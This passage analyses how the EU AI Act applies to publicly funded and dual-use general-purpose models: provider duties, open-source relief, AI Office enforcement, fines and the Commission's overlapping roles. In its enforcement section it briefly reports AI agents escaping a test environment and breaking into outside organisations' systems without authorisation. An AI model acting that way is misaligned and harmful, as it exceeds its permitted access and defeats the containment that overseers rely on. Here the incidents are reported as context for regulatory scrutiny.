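A start-up that receives the Accelerator's ordinary dual-use support cannot avoid the conflict. It may include military applications only if it also advances civilian use, and if it meets this condition, it cannot claim an exclusively military purpose. Its grant agreement would be good evidence against it if it later relied on the exclusion. The conflict need not arise with the Accelerator's investments in critical defence technologies, because these can support a purely military product.

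Suppose a start-up uses dual-use support to train a language model that summarises reports, answers questions about them and drafts messages in several languages. The model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 3 trillion tokens. This takes about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The start-up licenses the model to a coastguard and a navy. The Act does not cover the navy's use, but the start-up must still meet the duties for general-purpose models.

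The start-up could build a separate tool for the navy and supply it only for military use. The exclusion would cover that tool, but not the shared model that the coastguard also uses. To keep its military work entirely outside the Act, the company would probably have to train a separate model for the navy, and a small company may not be able to afford two large training runs.

The planned awards for open-frontier models would rule out an exclusively military model more directly, because the winner has to release its model. This would be true even if an army were the model's first and largest user.

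A ministry that wants to keep its model outside the Act therefore has good reason to prefer its own government's computing hours, Defence Fund money or rented chips. This is defensible as regulation, since a model that civilians will use should meet civilian rules. But it partly undermines the aim of Recital 4, because the dual-use funding meant to attract defence developers to the gigafactories also makes it harder for them to use the exclusion.

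## What the AI Office can demand and enforce

Under the AI Act, the main duties of a university that publishes an ordinary general-purpose model under an open licence are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content. If the model were in the systemic-risk class, the university would have the same duties as OpenAI. In both cases the Commission could fine it up to €15 million for a breach, even if the model earned nothing. So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions, mostly of companies.

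### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online guide to the Act, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give developers who want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
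- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

The technical documentation has to cover the compute and energy used in training. On a shared supercomputer the hosting centre has the best records of both, so the provider should ask for them while the logs still exist. In a consortium, the provider also has to find out whether the partner that collected web pages respected opt-outs.

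### The open-source relief and its limit

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. They must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but they do not have to publish the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

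| | Closed model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | All four duties | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Systemic risk | All four duties and the extra ones in Article 55 | All four duties and the extra ones in Article 55 |

The limit is defensible. Publishing the weights lets outsiders study a model, which makes some of the paperwork less necessary, but it doesn't stop people misusing a dangerous model. It can make misuse easier, because users can remove the safety training and the provider cannot take the weights back. The AI Office also needs to know how the developers tested such a model, and the weights don't contain that information.

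The limit matters for EuroHPC's planned awards for open-frontier models, whose winners have to make their models widely available. If two winners publish their weights under the same open licence, but one trained its model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 1.1 × 10^25, their legal duties will probably differ. The first must provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, unless the Commission designates its model as posing systemic risk. The second must meet every obligation in the table's bottom row, unless the Commission accepts that its model poses no such risk. The award would then have pushed the second team towards openness without the usual legal benefit. Applicants should budget for the compliance work, which needs staff as well as chips.

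A winner whose model is below the threshold could also fail to qualify for the open-source exemption. "Widely available" does not necessarily mean open source, so a team that published its weights but banned some commercial uses might meet EuroHPC's requirement and still be subject to all four duties.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists the other three: assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure" with adequate cybersecurity.

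The security duty is awkward for a team using a public supercomputer, because the team controls neither the building nor the network. The team would have to rely on the hosting centre and should get the centre's commitments in writing. For an open model, protecting the weights from theft matters mainly before publication, though the duty still makes sense afterwards for unreleased versions.

Open release changes the other duties too. Once others have downloaded a model's weights, a university can't add a filter or block a user after something goes wrong, as a company that offers its model only through its own servers can. The university therefore has to do most of its risk mitigation before release. It may also not hear about serious incidents, which the Act defines as those in which an AI system leads, for example, to a death or to serious harm to property, because it may have no contact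 with whoever built that system. Publishing an address for incident reports would be an easy first step.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific commitments. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission that they have another adequate means of complying.

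Signing the Code could also reduce a fine, because the Commission must take commitments made under it into account. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* says signatories will have a lighter burden and more legal certainty. The AI Omnibus slightly weakened the Code's formal position by removing the Commission's power to approve it by implementing act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU made this change because, they said, such codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

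The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists the French company Mistral AI among the signatories. Mistral is private, but it used EuroHPC's Leonardo while developing its first model in 2023, so at least one beneficiary of public compute has signed. It is less clear whether any of the universities and research centres funded mainly by public money have signed.

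A university with an open model below the systemic-risk threshold has little reason to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It needs mainly the copyright chapter and the AI Office's template for the training summary, and it could follow both without signing. A consortium planning a model above 10^25 FLOP would gain more from signing, because it could follow the safety chapter instead of devising its own method of risk assessment and defending it to the Commission.

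### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the split between national and EU enforcement a hybrid model. That split does not extend to general-purpose models, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over their providers (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Spanish authorities therefore cannot fine the Barcelona Supercomputing Center for a missing training summary, but the Commission may be able to.

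#### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. It may first hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider. The formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

The open-source exemption does little to protect a university from the Commission's requests for information. A university that did not have to write technical documentation cannot hand it over, but the Commission can still ask, for example, how the university selected its training data, to check the university's summary of that data.

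Under Article 91, if a provider has no legal personality, the people authorised to represent it "by law or by their statutes" must answer the Commission's requests. The drafters evidently expected some providers to lack legal personality, which makes it a little more plausible that a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM could count as a provider. But a consortium formed through a grant agreement may have no statutes, and the Commission would probably still write to the coordinator.

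#### Evaluations

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the AI Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

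Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission can demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. Evaluators can get every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the provider may have to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluators.

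If the weights are published, the Commission can download the model. An unpublished version on a public supercomputer is harder to access, because the provider can share its own account but cannot promise access to a machine that belongs to someone else. Providers must ensure that technical "or other" constraints do not materially impede an evaluation, so a computing contract that bans outside access could put them in breach. A clause allowing access for regulators would avoid this.

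Finding independent experts may be harder for public models than for commercial ones, because large consortia employ many of Europe's specialists in multilingual language models. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must consider shared personnel, governance and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An expert from one of OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners, for example, would be unlikely to qualify as independent for an evaluation of Prelude.

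#### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure. The Commission can request that a provider:

- comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

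Although the Act uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A provider of a model with systemic risk can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can order a model restricted or withdrawn even if it is not a model with systemic risk. In theory, it could order a university to take down a small model because it had no training summary. But the measure has to be "necessary and appropriate", and asking the university to write the summary would normally be enough.

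It is unclear what recalling an open model would involve. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems. A provider can remove the weights from its download page and ask others to do the same. This would reach many ordinary users, but the provider cannot delete copies people already have.

The most useful time to stop an open model is therefore before its release. The implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an infringement at first sight. But a provider has few duties before its first release, so there may be no infringement yet, except perhaps a failure to notify. The Act's Articles 91 to 93 also do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that an implementing regulation, which is meant to fill in details, cannot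 add such a power. The Commission would have a stronger case against a new version of a model already on the market, because the provider's duties would already apply.

#### Fines

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores or misleads the Commission, fails to carry out a required measure, or refuses access to a model.

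The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that figure the ceiling is the same for everyone:

| Provider | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or grant-funded project | None | €0 | €15 million |
| Start-up | €2 million | €60,000 | €15 million |
| Medium-sized developer | €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
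| Large developer | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

For the start-up in the table, the maximum fine equals seven and a half years of revenue. Small companies that break the rules for AI systems face much lower limits, because their maximum is whichever of the two amounts is lower. In 2026 legislators extended this protection to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, but added nothing similar to Article 101. The same start-up could therefore face a maximum of €60,000 for most breaches involving its chatbot and €15 million for one involving the model inside it.

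A university's public funding may not count as turnover, but this matters only for very large institutions. If a research organisation had an income of €900 million and all of it counted, the maximum fine would be €27 million. If only €100 million of contract research counted, the maximum would be €15 million.

Fines could be lower than these ceilings, because the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate. The Commission would find it hard to defend fining a university several million euros for publishing its summary late.

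### Can the Commission fine a public authority?

Article 99(8) lets member states decide how far fines apply to their own public bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). Article 101 has no such rule. It applies to "providers", which the Act defines to include public authorities, so on its plain wording the Commission can fine a ministry or a public university that releases a general-purpose model.

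A member state could object that Article 99(8) is not limited to fines by national authorities. The article covers the extent to which "administrative fines may be imposed on public authorities" in that state, and a Commission fine is arguably an administrative fine. A state that had exempted its universities from fines might therefore argue that the exemption also covers Commission fines.

That reading is possible but weak. Article 99 is mostly about penalties that member states lay down, and it would be odd for national law to limit a power that EU law gives the Commission. When the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave the AI Office power to fine providers of certain AI systems in the AI Omnibus, they applied paragraphs 3 to 7 of Article 99 but left out paragraph 8. They may not have been thinking of public bodies, but the omission is further evidence against the member state's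 position.

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes Commission decisions imposing payments, such as fines, directly enforceable only against "persons other than States". A university with its own legal personality would probably count as such a person, but a ministry is normally part of the state. If a ministry refused to pay, the Commission might have to take the member state to court.

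For most public bodies, an order to fix the problem would make more sense than a fine, which would only move taxpayers' money from one budget to another. The threat of a fine could still be useful against a body that ignores the Commission's letters.

### What the Omnibus changed for AI systems

Many public bodies will build a product on their own model. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Office became the only supervisor of most such systems. This also applies when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, and to systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

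The European Parliament and Council of the EU made exceptions for several sensitive areas, where national authorities remain in charge:

- products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act, such as medical devices;
- critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions;
- the administration of justice.

The exception for police and border forces depends on who provides the system, not who uses it. It ends with a reference to Article 74(6), which is about financial institutions, so the reference presumably limits only the part of the exception that concerns them.

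| System | Who supervises the system's provider |
|---|---|
| A university's student helpdesk, built on the university's own model | AI Office |
| A tax office's assistant, built on another organisation's model | National authority |
| A police force's search tool, built on its own model | National authority |
| A company's search tool for police, built on the company's own model | AI Office |
| An EU institution's drafting tool, built on its own model | European Data Protection Supervisor |

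In the fourth row, a national authority still supervises the police force using the tool, because the AI Office supervises users only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. If a police force built its own tool, a national authority would supervise the system. If the force had also released the model, the AI Office would supervise the model, and the two regulators might disagree about the same weights.

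The AI Office has stronger powers to investigate AI systems than models. For systems, it can enter an operator's premises, copy records, seal rooms and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for continued non-compliance. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain no power to enter premises. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when explaining how to set amounts, but does not give the Commission power to impose them on model providers. If an inspection involved a public authority's data or system, a national authority would have to assist.

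Even for systems, the AI Office could inspect only the operator's own premises. If a university's chatbot ran at a national computing centre, the Office could inspect the university but would need another legal basis to enter the centre's machine room.

### Finding an unreleased or secret model

The AI Office depends heavily on others to tell it about unreleased models. The developer is the obvious source, but it will not notify the Office if it thinks it is exempt. Companies that build on a model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but this is of little use when the developer has not given anyone else access to the model.

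A whistleblower has a better chance of exposing such a model. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a general complaint tool, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. An engineer on a ministry's project could use the whistleblower tool to report that civilian departments had started using a supposedly military model, although secrecy laws might make this dangerous.

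Computing records could also reveal a large training run. The Commission sits on EuroHPC's Governing Board, so it should hear about the biggest allocations from the Union's share of computing time. It would see less of a member state's share, and probably less still of commercial capacity. The AI Office cannot use Article 91 to question a computing centre, because the article covers only the model's provider. If EuroHPC asked applicants about their release plans and expected training compute, it could pass the answers to the AI Office.

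### Who decides a disputed exemption?

A developer that decides it is exempt does not comply with the Act, and its decision stands unless a regulator examines it. For general-purpose models, that regulator is the Commission, whose exclusive powers imply that it must first decide whether the Act applies. National authorities make the same decision for the systems they supervise.

Requests for information create a circular problem. The Commission can question only a "provider", and a university that says it never released its model will deny being one. But the Commission may need the university's answers to check this. The most workable solution would be for the Commission to send a request if it has evidence of a release, such as a download link or a customer, and let the university dispute it. A request based only on a large computing award would be much weaker.

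Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. A defence ministry could rely on this article directly. A company that had trained a model for the ministry would need its government's support to do so, and the Commission could still ask the company about its work unrelated to defence.

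#### What the courts can do

A provider normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Bringing the case does not automatically suspend the decision, so a provider facing a withdrawal order would also have to ask for urgent relief.

Article 101 gives the courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. A university could argue in its defence that Article 2(6) exempts its model, and the courts might finally explain what "put into service" means for a model.

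The Act is less clear about when a provider can go to court. The Commission demands access to a model by formal decision, which the provider can challenge. For information, Article 91 mentions only a "request" and no right of review. A provider that considers the request unlawful may have to refuse it and wait for a fine before it can go to court. The Omnibus solved this problem for AI systems by distinguishing voluntary requests from binding decisions that the Court can review.

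Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may see unredacted versions of some of them. The general time limit for a fine is five years from the infringement or, if it continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years in total.

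These periods are long for academic projects. By the time the first letter arrives, a three-year grant may have ended and the people who chose the training data may have left. The coordinator should therefore keep the records for at least five years after the model was last available.

National courts would mainly hear disputes about systems under national supervision. If a police force claimed the national-security exclusion for its search tool, a national judge could ask the Court of Justice to interpret Article 2(3). The Court's answer would also guide the Commission when it dealt with models.

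### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the start of enforcement announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

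The letters had the heading "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a provider does not have to answer a "simple request", but the text of Article 91 has no such option and requires the provider to supply the information. A research centre that received one of these letters about its model would be unwise to assume that answering is voluntary.

The Commission sharpened its public statements after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman warning on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews,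 links the requests to one incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The outcome could also affect public projects, because one incident began in a test environment and the Act excludes much testing before release. If the Commission successfully asserts its powers over such tests, a university running autonomous agents on a EuroHPC machine would have less reason to assume that its laboratory work is outside the AI Office's authority.

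The November summary in Uuk's newsletter still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a model off the market. There is also no public sign that it has pursued a university or a publicly funded research centre.

#### Staff

The AI Office is unlikely to mount a broad campaign against small public models because it has few staff. Virkkunen said that 40 of them work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. The EU's cybersecurity agency provides some support. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, according to 1848's *Commission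 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, considers the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Legislators partly accepted the point in the Omnibus, which entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

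With so few people, the AI Office will presumably concentrate on the most capable models and on incidents that reach the news. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers. The Office is more likely to learn of a small university model through a complaint, for instance from a publisher that recognises its books in the training summary. A publicly funded model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be one of very few in Europe, so the Office would have good reason to examine it closely.

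## When the EU funds, owns or trains the model itself

The first publicly funded European model to pass 10^25 FLOP could come from a consortium chosen by the European Commission. On 19 June 2026, the Commission selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The Commission says the winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

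That is enough to put the model close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At 40% utilisation, reaching it would take about 800 H100s a year, or 2.5% of 32,000 H100s. JUPITER has 24,000 H100-equivalents, and Leonardo's older chips add about 4,200. With LUMI and MareNostrum 5 as well, the full award would take the model slightly past the threshold, although trial runs and idle chips could easily keep it below. The team is planning a large model, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026) reports a proposal for more than 400 billion parameters.

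Funding a model does not make the Commission its provider, so Domyn or the consortium would have to comply with the AI Act. But the Commission would have to supervise a model it had selected and promoted.

### The Commission's overlapping roles

| Role | What the Commission does |
|---|---|
| Funder | Casts the Union's half of the votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board |
| Gatekeeper | Sits on the public governance body of each gigafactory |
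| Competition judge | Chose EUROPA to build an open frontier model |
| Developer | Trains and releases language models through its translation department |
| Supervisor | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office |

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, which is also responsible for EU investment in high-performance computing, according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. The office is therefore not an independent agency, and the people who make EuroHPC policy and those who would investigate a model trained on EuroHPC machines have the same director-general, Roberto Viola, and commissioner, Henna Virkkunen.

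The Office also promotes AI. Two of the six units the European Commission lists, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", have obvious supervisory work. The others include "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination". This mix seems deliberate. When the Commission presented the Office in May 2024, a senior official told Agence Europe that the Office's structure should help improve the analysis of European funding.

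### What the Commission controls at a gigafactory

The Commission can veto the main gigafactory decisions, such as choosing the consortia and setting the conditions for the Union's computing time. To approve them, it also needs the qualified majority of member states described earlier.

The Council of the EU set a different voting rule for Governing Board decisions about a gigafactory's public governance body. The states vote in proportion to the money they have committed to that site, and a decision needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. Since the Union holds 50%, it needs the support of states that provided at least half of the national money. If France provided 60% of that money and Italy 40%, France would have 30% of the total votes and Italy 20%. The Union could then pass a decision with France's support, but not with Italy's alone.

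The consortium runs the gigafactory, but the governance body must approve in advance the foreign access agreements mentioned earlier, any major change in ownership, control or finances, any move of critical assets out of the Union, and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

The body would have a say if an American fund wanted to buy the consortium, or if the owners wanted to stop training models and rent out the chips for video games. Its powers do not include reviewing models for safety, so a Dutch start-up that trained a model capable of helping someone design a pathogen would not need the body's approval.

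The funders could add safety conditions through the hosting agreement, which must give the Union "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect its strategic interests and security. That wording could support a rule on securing model weights, for example, but it would be a weak basis for requiring every model to be tested for dangerous capabilities.

The agreement must also record any other interests the Union gains if InvestEU, an EU investment programme, puts money into the consortium. The Union could then be both a customer of the gigafactory and an investor in it. If the consortium released its own model, the Commission would supervise a business in which the Union had a financial stake.

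The Council requires the hosting agreement to contain "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards" if a technology supplier joins a consortium, presumably so that a chipmaker cannot simply choose its own chips. There is no matching provision for the Commission's position as both funder and supervisor.

### Would the Commission go easy on a model it backed?

Suppose EUROPA released a model above the threshold without properly assessing its risks. The AI Office could fine the provider or restrict the model, but either would suggest that the Commission had picked the wrong team and made poor use of a year of scarce computing time. This could influence the Office's decision even if nobody gave an improper order, because the Office has a lot of discretion. It could hold a few meetings, accept a promise to do better and move on to one of the many other companies that need its attention.

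No one appears to have published this specific criticism about models trained on EuroHPC machines. Published complaints about the AI Office have mostly concerned its small staff and budget. There is also no record of fines yet that could be used to test the suspicion.

Some of the Commission's incentives favour strict enforcement. A serious incident involving an EU-funded model would embarrass it far more than correcting a problem early, and American companies under investigation would be quick to complain if EU-funded models got special treatment. The Commission has also long fined companies that receive EU research grants when they break competition law. However, a separate competition department investigates those cases, while DG CONNECT handles both funding and enforcement for AI.

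The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees AI systems in the EU institutions, has to certify some biometric systems before use and police them afterwards. It plans procedures and, when required, "functional separation" between these jobs to prevent conflicts of interest, according to its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026). The Act does not similarly require the AI Office to separate promotion from enforcement, but the Commission could separate them voluntarily.

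#### How much the outside checks help

The courts are much better at correcting an AI Office that is too harsh than one that is too lenient. A provider can challenge a fine, but a rights group that wanted the Commission to impose one would have to show that the Commission had a legal duty to act, and Article 101 says only that it "may" fine a provider. A fined competitor could complain that EUROPA had not been fined for the same conduct, but the EU courts do not generally excuse one company because another went unpunished.

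The scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert makes it harder for the AI Office to claim later that it did not know about the risk, but the Commission does not have to open an evaluation in response.

**The European AI Board** can press for action when the AI Office consults it before an evaluation. Many of the governments represented on the Board plan to buy gigafactory time, so it is less detached from the funding than it looks. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Office acts as the Board's secretariat and gives the panel administrative support. A secretariat usually has some influence over what reaches the agenda, though the Office's support need not compromise the advice of either body's members.

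Independent evaluators would make the findings more credible, but the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model and whom to appoint. The independence rules described earlier focus on experts' ties to providers. If the Union funded the model, the Commission should also check whether an expert helped select the project or works on another part of the same programme.

The European Court of Auditors can examine whether the Commission spent EU money well, but it cannot order changes to a model. Its 2024 report on EU AI policy called for stronger governance and more investment. Those recommendations could improve how the Commission runs its projects, but could also encourage it to fund more models.

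Legislators added a more useful check for AI systems in the AI Omnibus. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act if it has good reason to suspect that a system under the Office's supervision breaks the rules. Under the new Article 75(2a), the Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Legislators did not create an equivalent for models. Creating one would be a fairly modest reform, and would force the Commission to justify not acting on a funded model.

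### The Commission's own language model

The Commission already develops AI models as well as funding them. Slator (2026), a language-industry news site, reports that the Commission's translation department, DG Translation, released the EU Institutional LLM on 16 July 2026. The department started from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, and trained it further on Euramis, a database of professionally translated EU texts. The release includes a base model and a version that follows instructions.

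DG Translation used several EuroHPC machines. According to the European Commission, DG Translation's engineers built up their skills on MeluXina in Luxembourg, did more intensive training on Leonardo and tested the efficiency of their methods on MareNostrum 5. DG CONNECT, the department that includes the AI Office, helped with the model through a partnership under the Digital Europe Programme.

#### Is the Commission a provider?

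The answer depends on whether DG Translation used more than a third of Mixtral's original training compute. EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* records an award of 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo. Each node has four chips, so this comes to 200,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that would produce:

**200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP**

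This is only an upper estimate for the Leonardo work, because some of the time probably went to experiments. Mistral has not published the number of tokens it used to train Mixtral, which makes the comparison difficult:

- If Mistral used more than about 3.3 trillion tokens, the whole Leonardo award would stay below a third of the original compute, and the Commission would not be a new provider.
- If the Commission cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP applies. About two-fifths of the award would be enough to exceed it.

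Mixtral uses roughly 13 billion parameters for each token, so the fixed limit corresponds to training on about 430 billion tokens. Euramis may well be too small to supply that many without repetition, but repeated passes count towards the limit. The Commission can calculate from its own logs whether training exceeded the limit, and could publish the result.

If the model did pass the limit, DG Translation's other defences would be weak. The release came almost a year after the duties for model providers began, so the extra time for older models would not apply. DG Translation would also find it hard to claim a purely scientific purpose, since the model already powers eSummary, the Commission's document-summarising service. It could argue that a free public release is not a commercial activity, but the licence allows commercial reuse.

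It would also be unclear whether the model qualifies for the open-source relief. Slator reports that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence but that only legal entities based in the EU can get access. If that restriction disqualifies the model, the Commission would have to meet all four ordinary duties, but only for its own changes and data.

#### Who would enforce the duties?

The Commission would have to enforce these obligations against itself, since the AI Office and DG Translation are both part of it. The AI Office could send DG Translation questions and might well get good answers. But a fine would only move money within the EU budget, and DG Translation could hardly take the AI Office to court over it.

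The European Parliament has published EuroLLM-22B-EU-legislative, which appears to be an adaptation of a larger EuroLLM model. Adapting a model to legislative text should normally take far less than a third of the original training compute, so the Parliament probably does not count as the provider of a new model. If it trained its own model from scratch, the Commission would have to supervise the Parliament, which can force the Commission to resign.

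EuroHPC could also release a model under its own name. It is a separate legal entity, so the Commission could address a decision to it and, on the plain wording of the Act, fine it up to €15 million. But the Commission holds half the votes on EuroHPC's board and would probably have approved the project that led to the fine.

### The gap between the EDPS and the AI Office

The EDPS is the outside supervisor for AI systems at about 80 EU institutions, bodies and agencies. It can demand documents, carry out unannounced inspections and order a system's withdrawal. It insists that its independence extends to systems "used by the Commission itself". If eSummary breaks the Act's rules for AI systems, the EDPS is responsible for enforcing them.

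Under Article 100 of the Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a banned AI practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches involving an AI system. The second figure is a twentieth of the €15 million maximum for a university or start-up that provides a general-purpose model.

Whether the EDPS can also enforce the model duties depends on how one reads two parts of the Act. Article 70(9) makes it the competent authority for EU bodies that fall within the Act's scope, without limiting that role to AI systems. *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* (Parisini, 2025), a presentation by a policy officer in the EDPS's AI unit, describes the EDPS as the "sole AI competent authority" for EU institutions. On that reading, DG Translation would answer to the EDPS for both the model and eSummary.

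But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models, with no exception for EU bodies. In Recital 31 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council repeated that this power is exclusive. They excluded EU bodies' *systems* from the AI Office's supervision because the EDPS supervises those. The EDPS's strategy for 2026 and 2027 also covers systems, and the €750,000 fine is for AI systems that break the rules. The Commission therefore seems to have the better claim to supervise the models.

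Even for AI systems, the division of supervision is less clear than it should be. The EDPB (the board of European data-protection authorities) and the EDPS welcomed the recital about EU bodies' systems in their joint opinion on the Omnibus proposal, but the final Article 75(1) still does not mention the exception for those systems. Read alone, it would make the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of a system that an EU institution builds on its own model. Article 74(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged, and the recital point to the EDPS instead. A court would probably follow them, but one sentence in Article 75 would have avoided the question.

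If the Commission is the provider of a model, the model duties still apply, but no outside authority clearly has the power to enforce them. The EDPS could examine personal data in the training text under data-protection law, or ask about the model while checking eSummary. Neither check would cover all the model duties, and a tool that only summarises documents will usually face few requirements as an AI system.

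People could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. In a March speech, the EDPS (2026) listed the Ombudsman among the fundamental-rights authorities under the Act, which gives the Ombudsman a formal way to get information about EU bodies' AI systems. If the Commission had not published a training summary, the Ombudsman could embarrass it into publishing one but could not order it to.

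Legislators could close the gap by making the EDPS responsible for models that EU bodies release, with technical help from the AI Office. This would give the Commission an outside supervisor, but the EDPS would need more people. It already says that getting enough staff and money is a challenge, with potentially hundreds of AI systems to supervise. Until the law changes, the Commission could ask independent evaluators to check its models and publish what they find.
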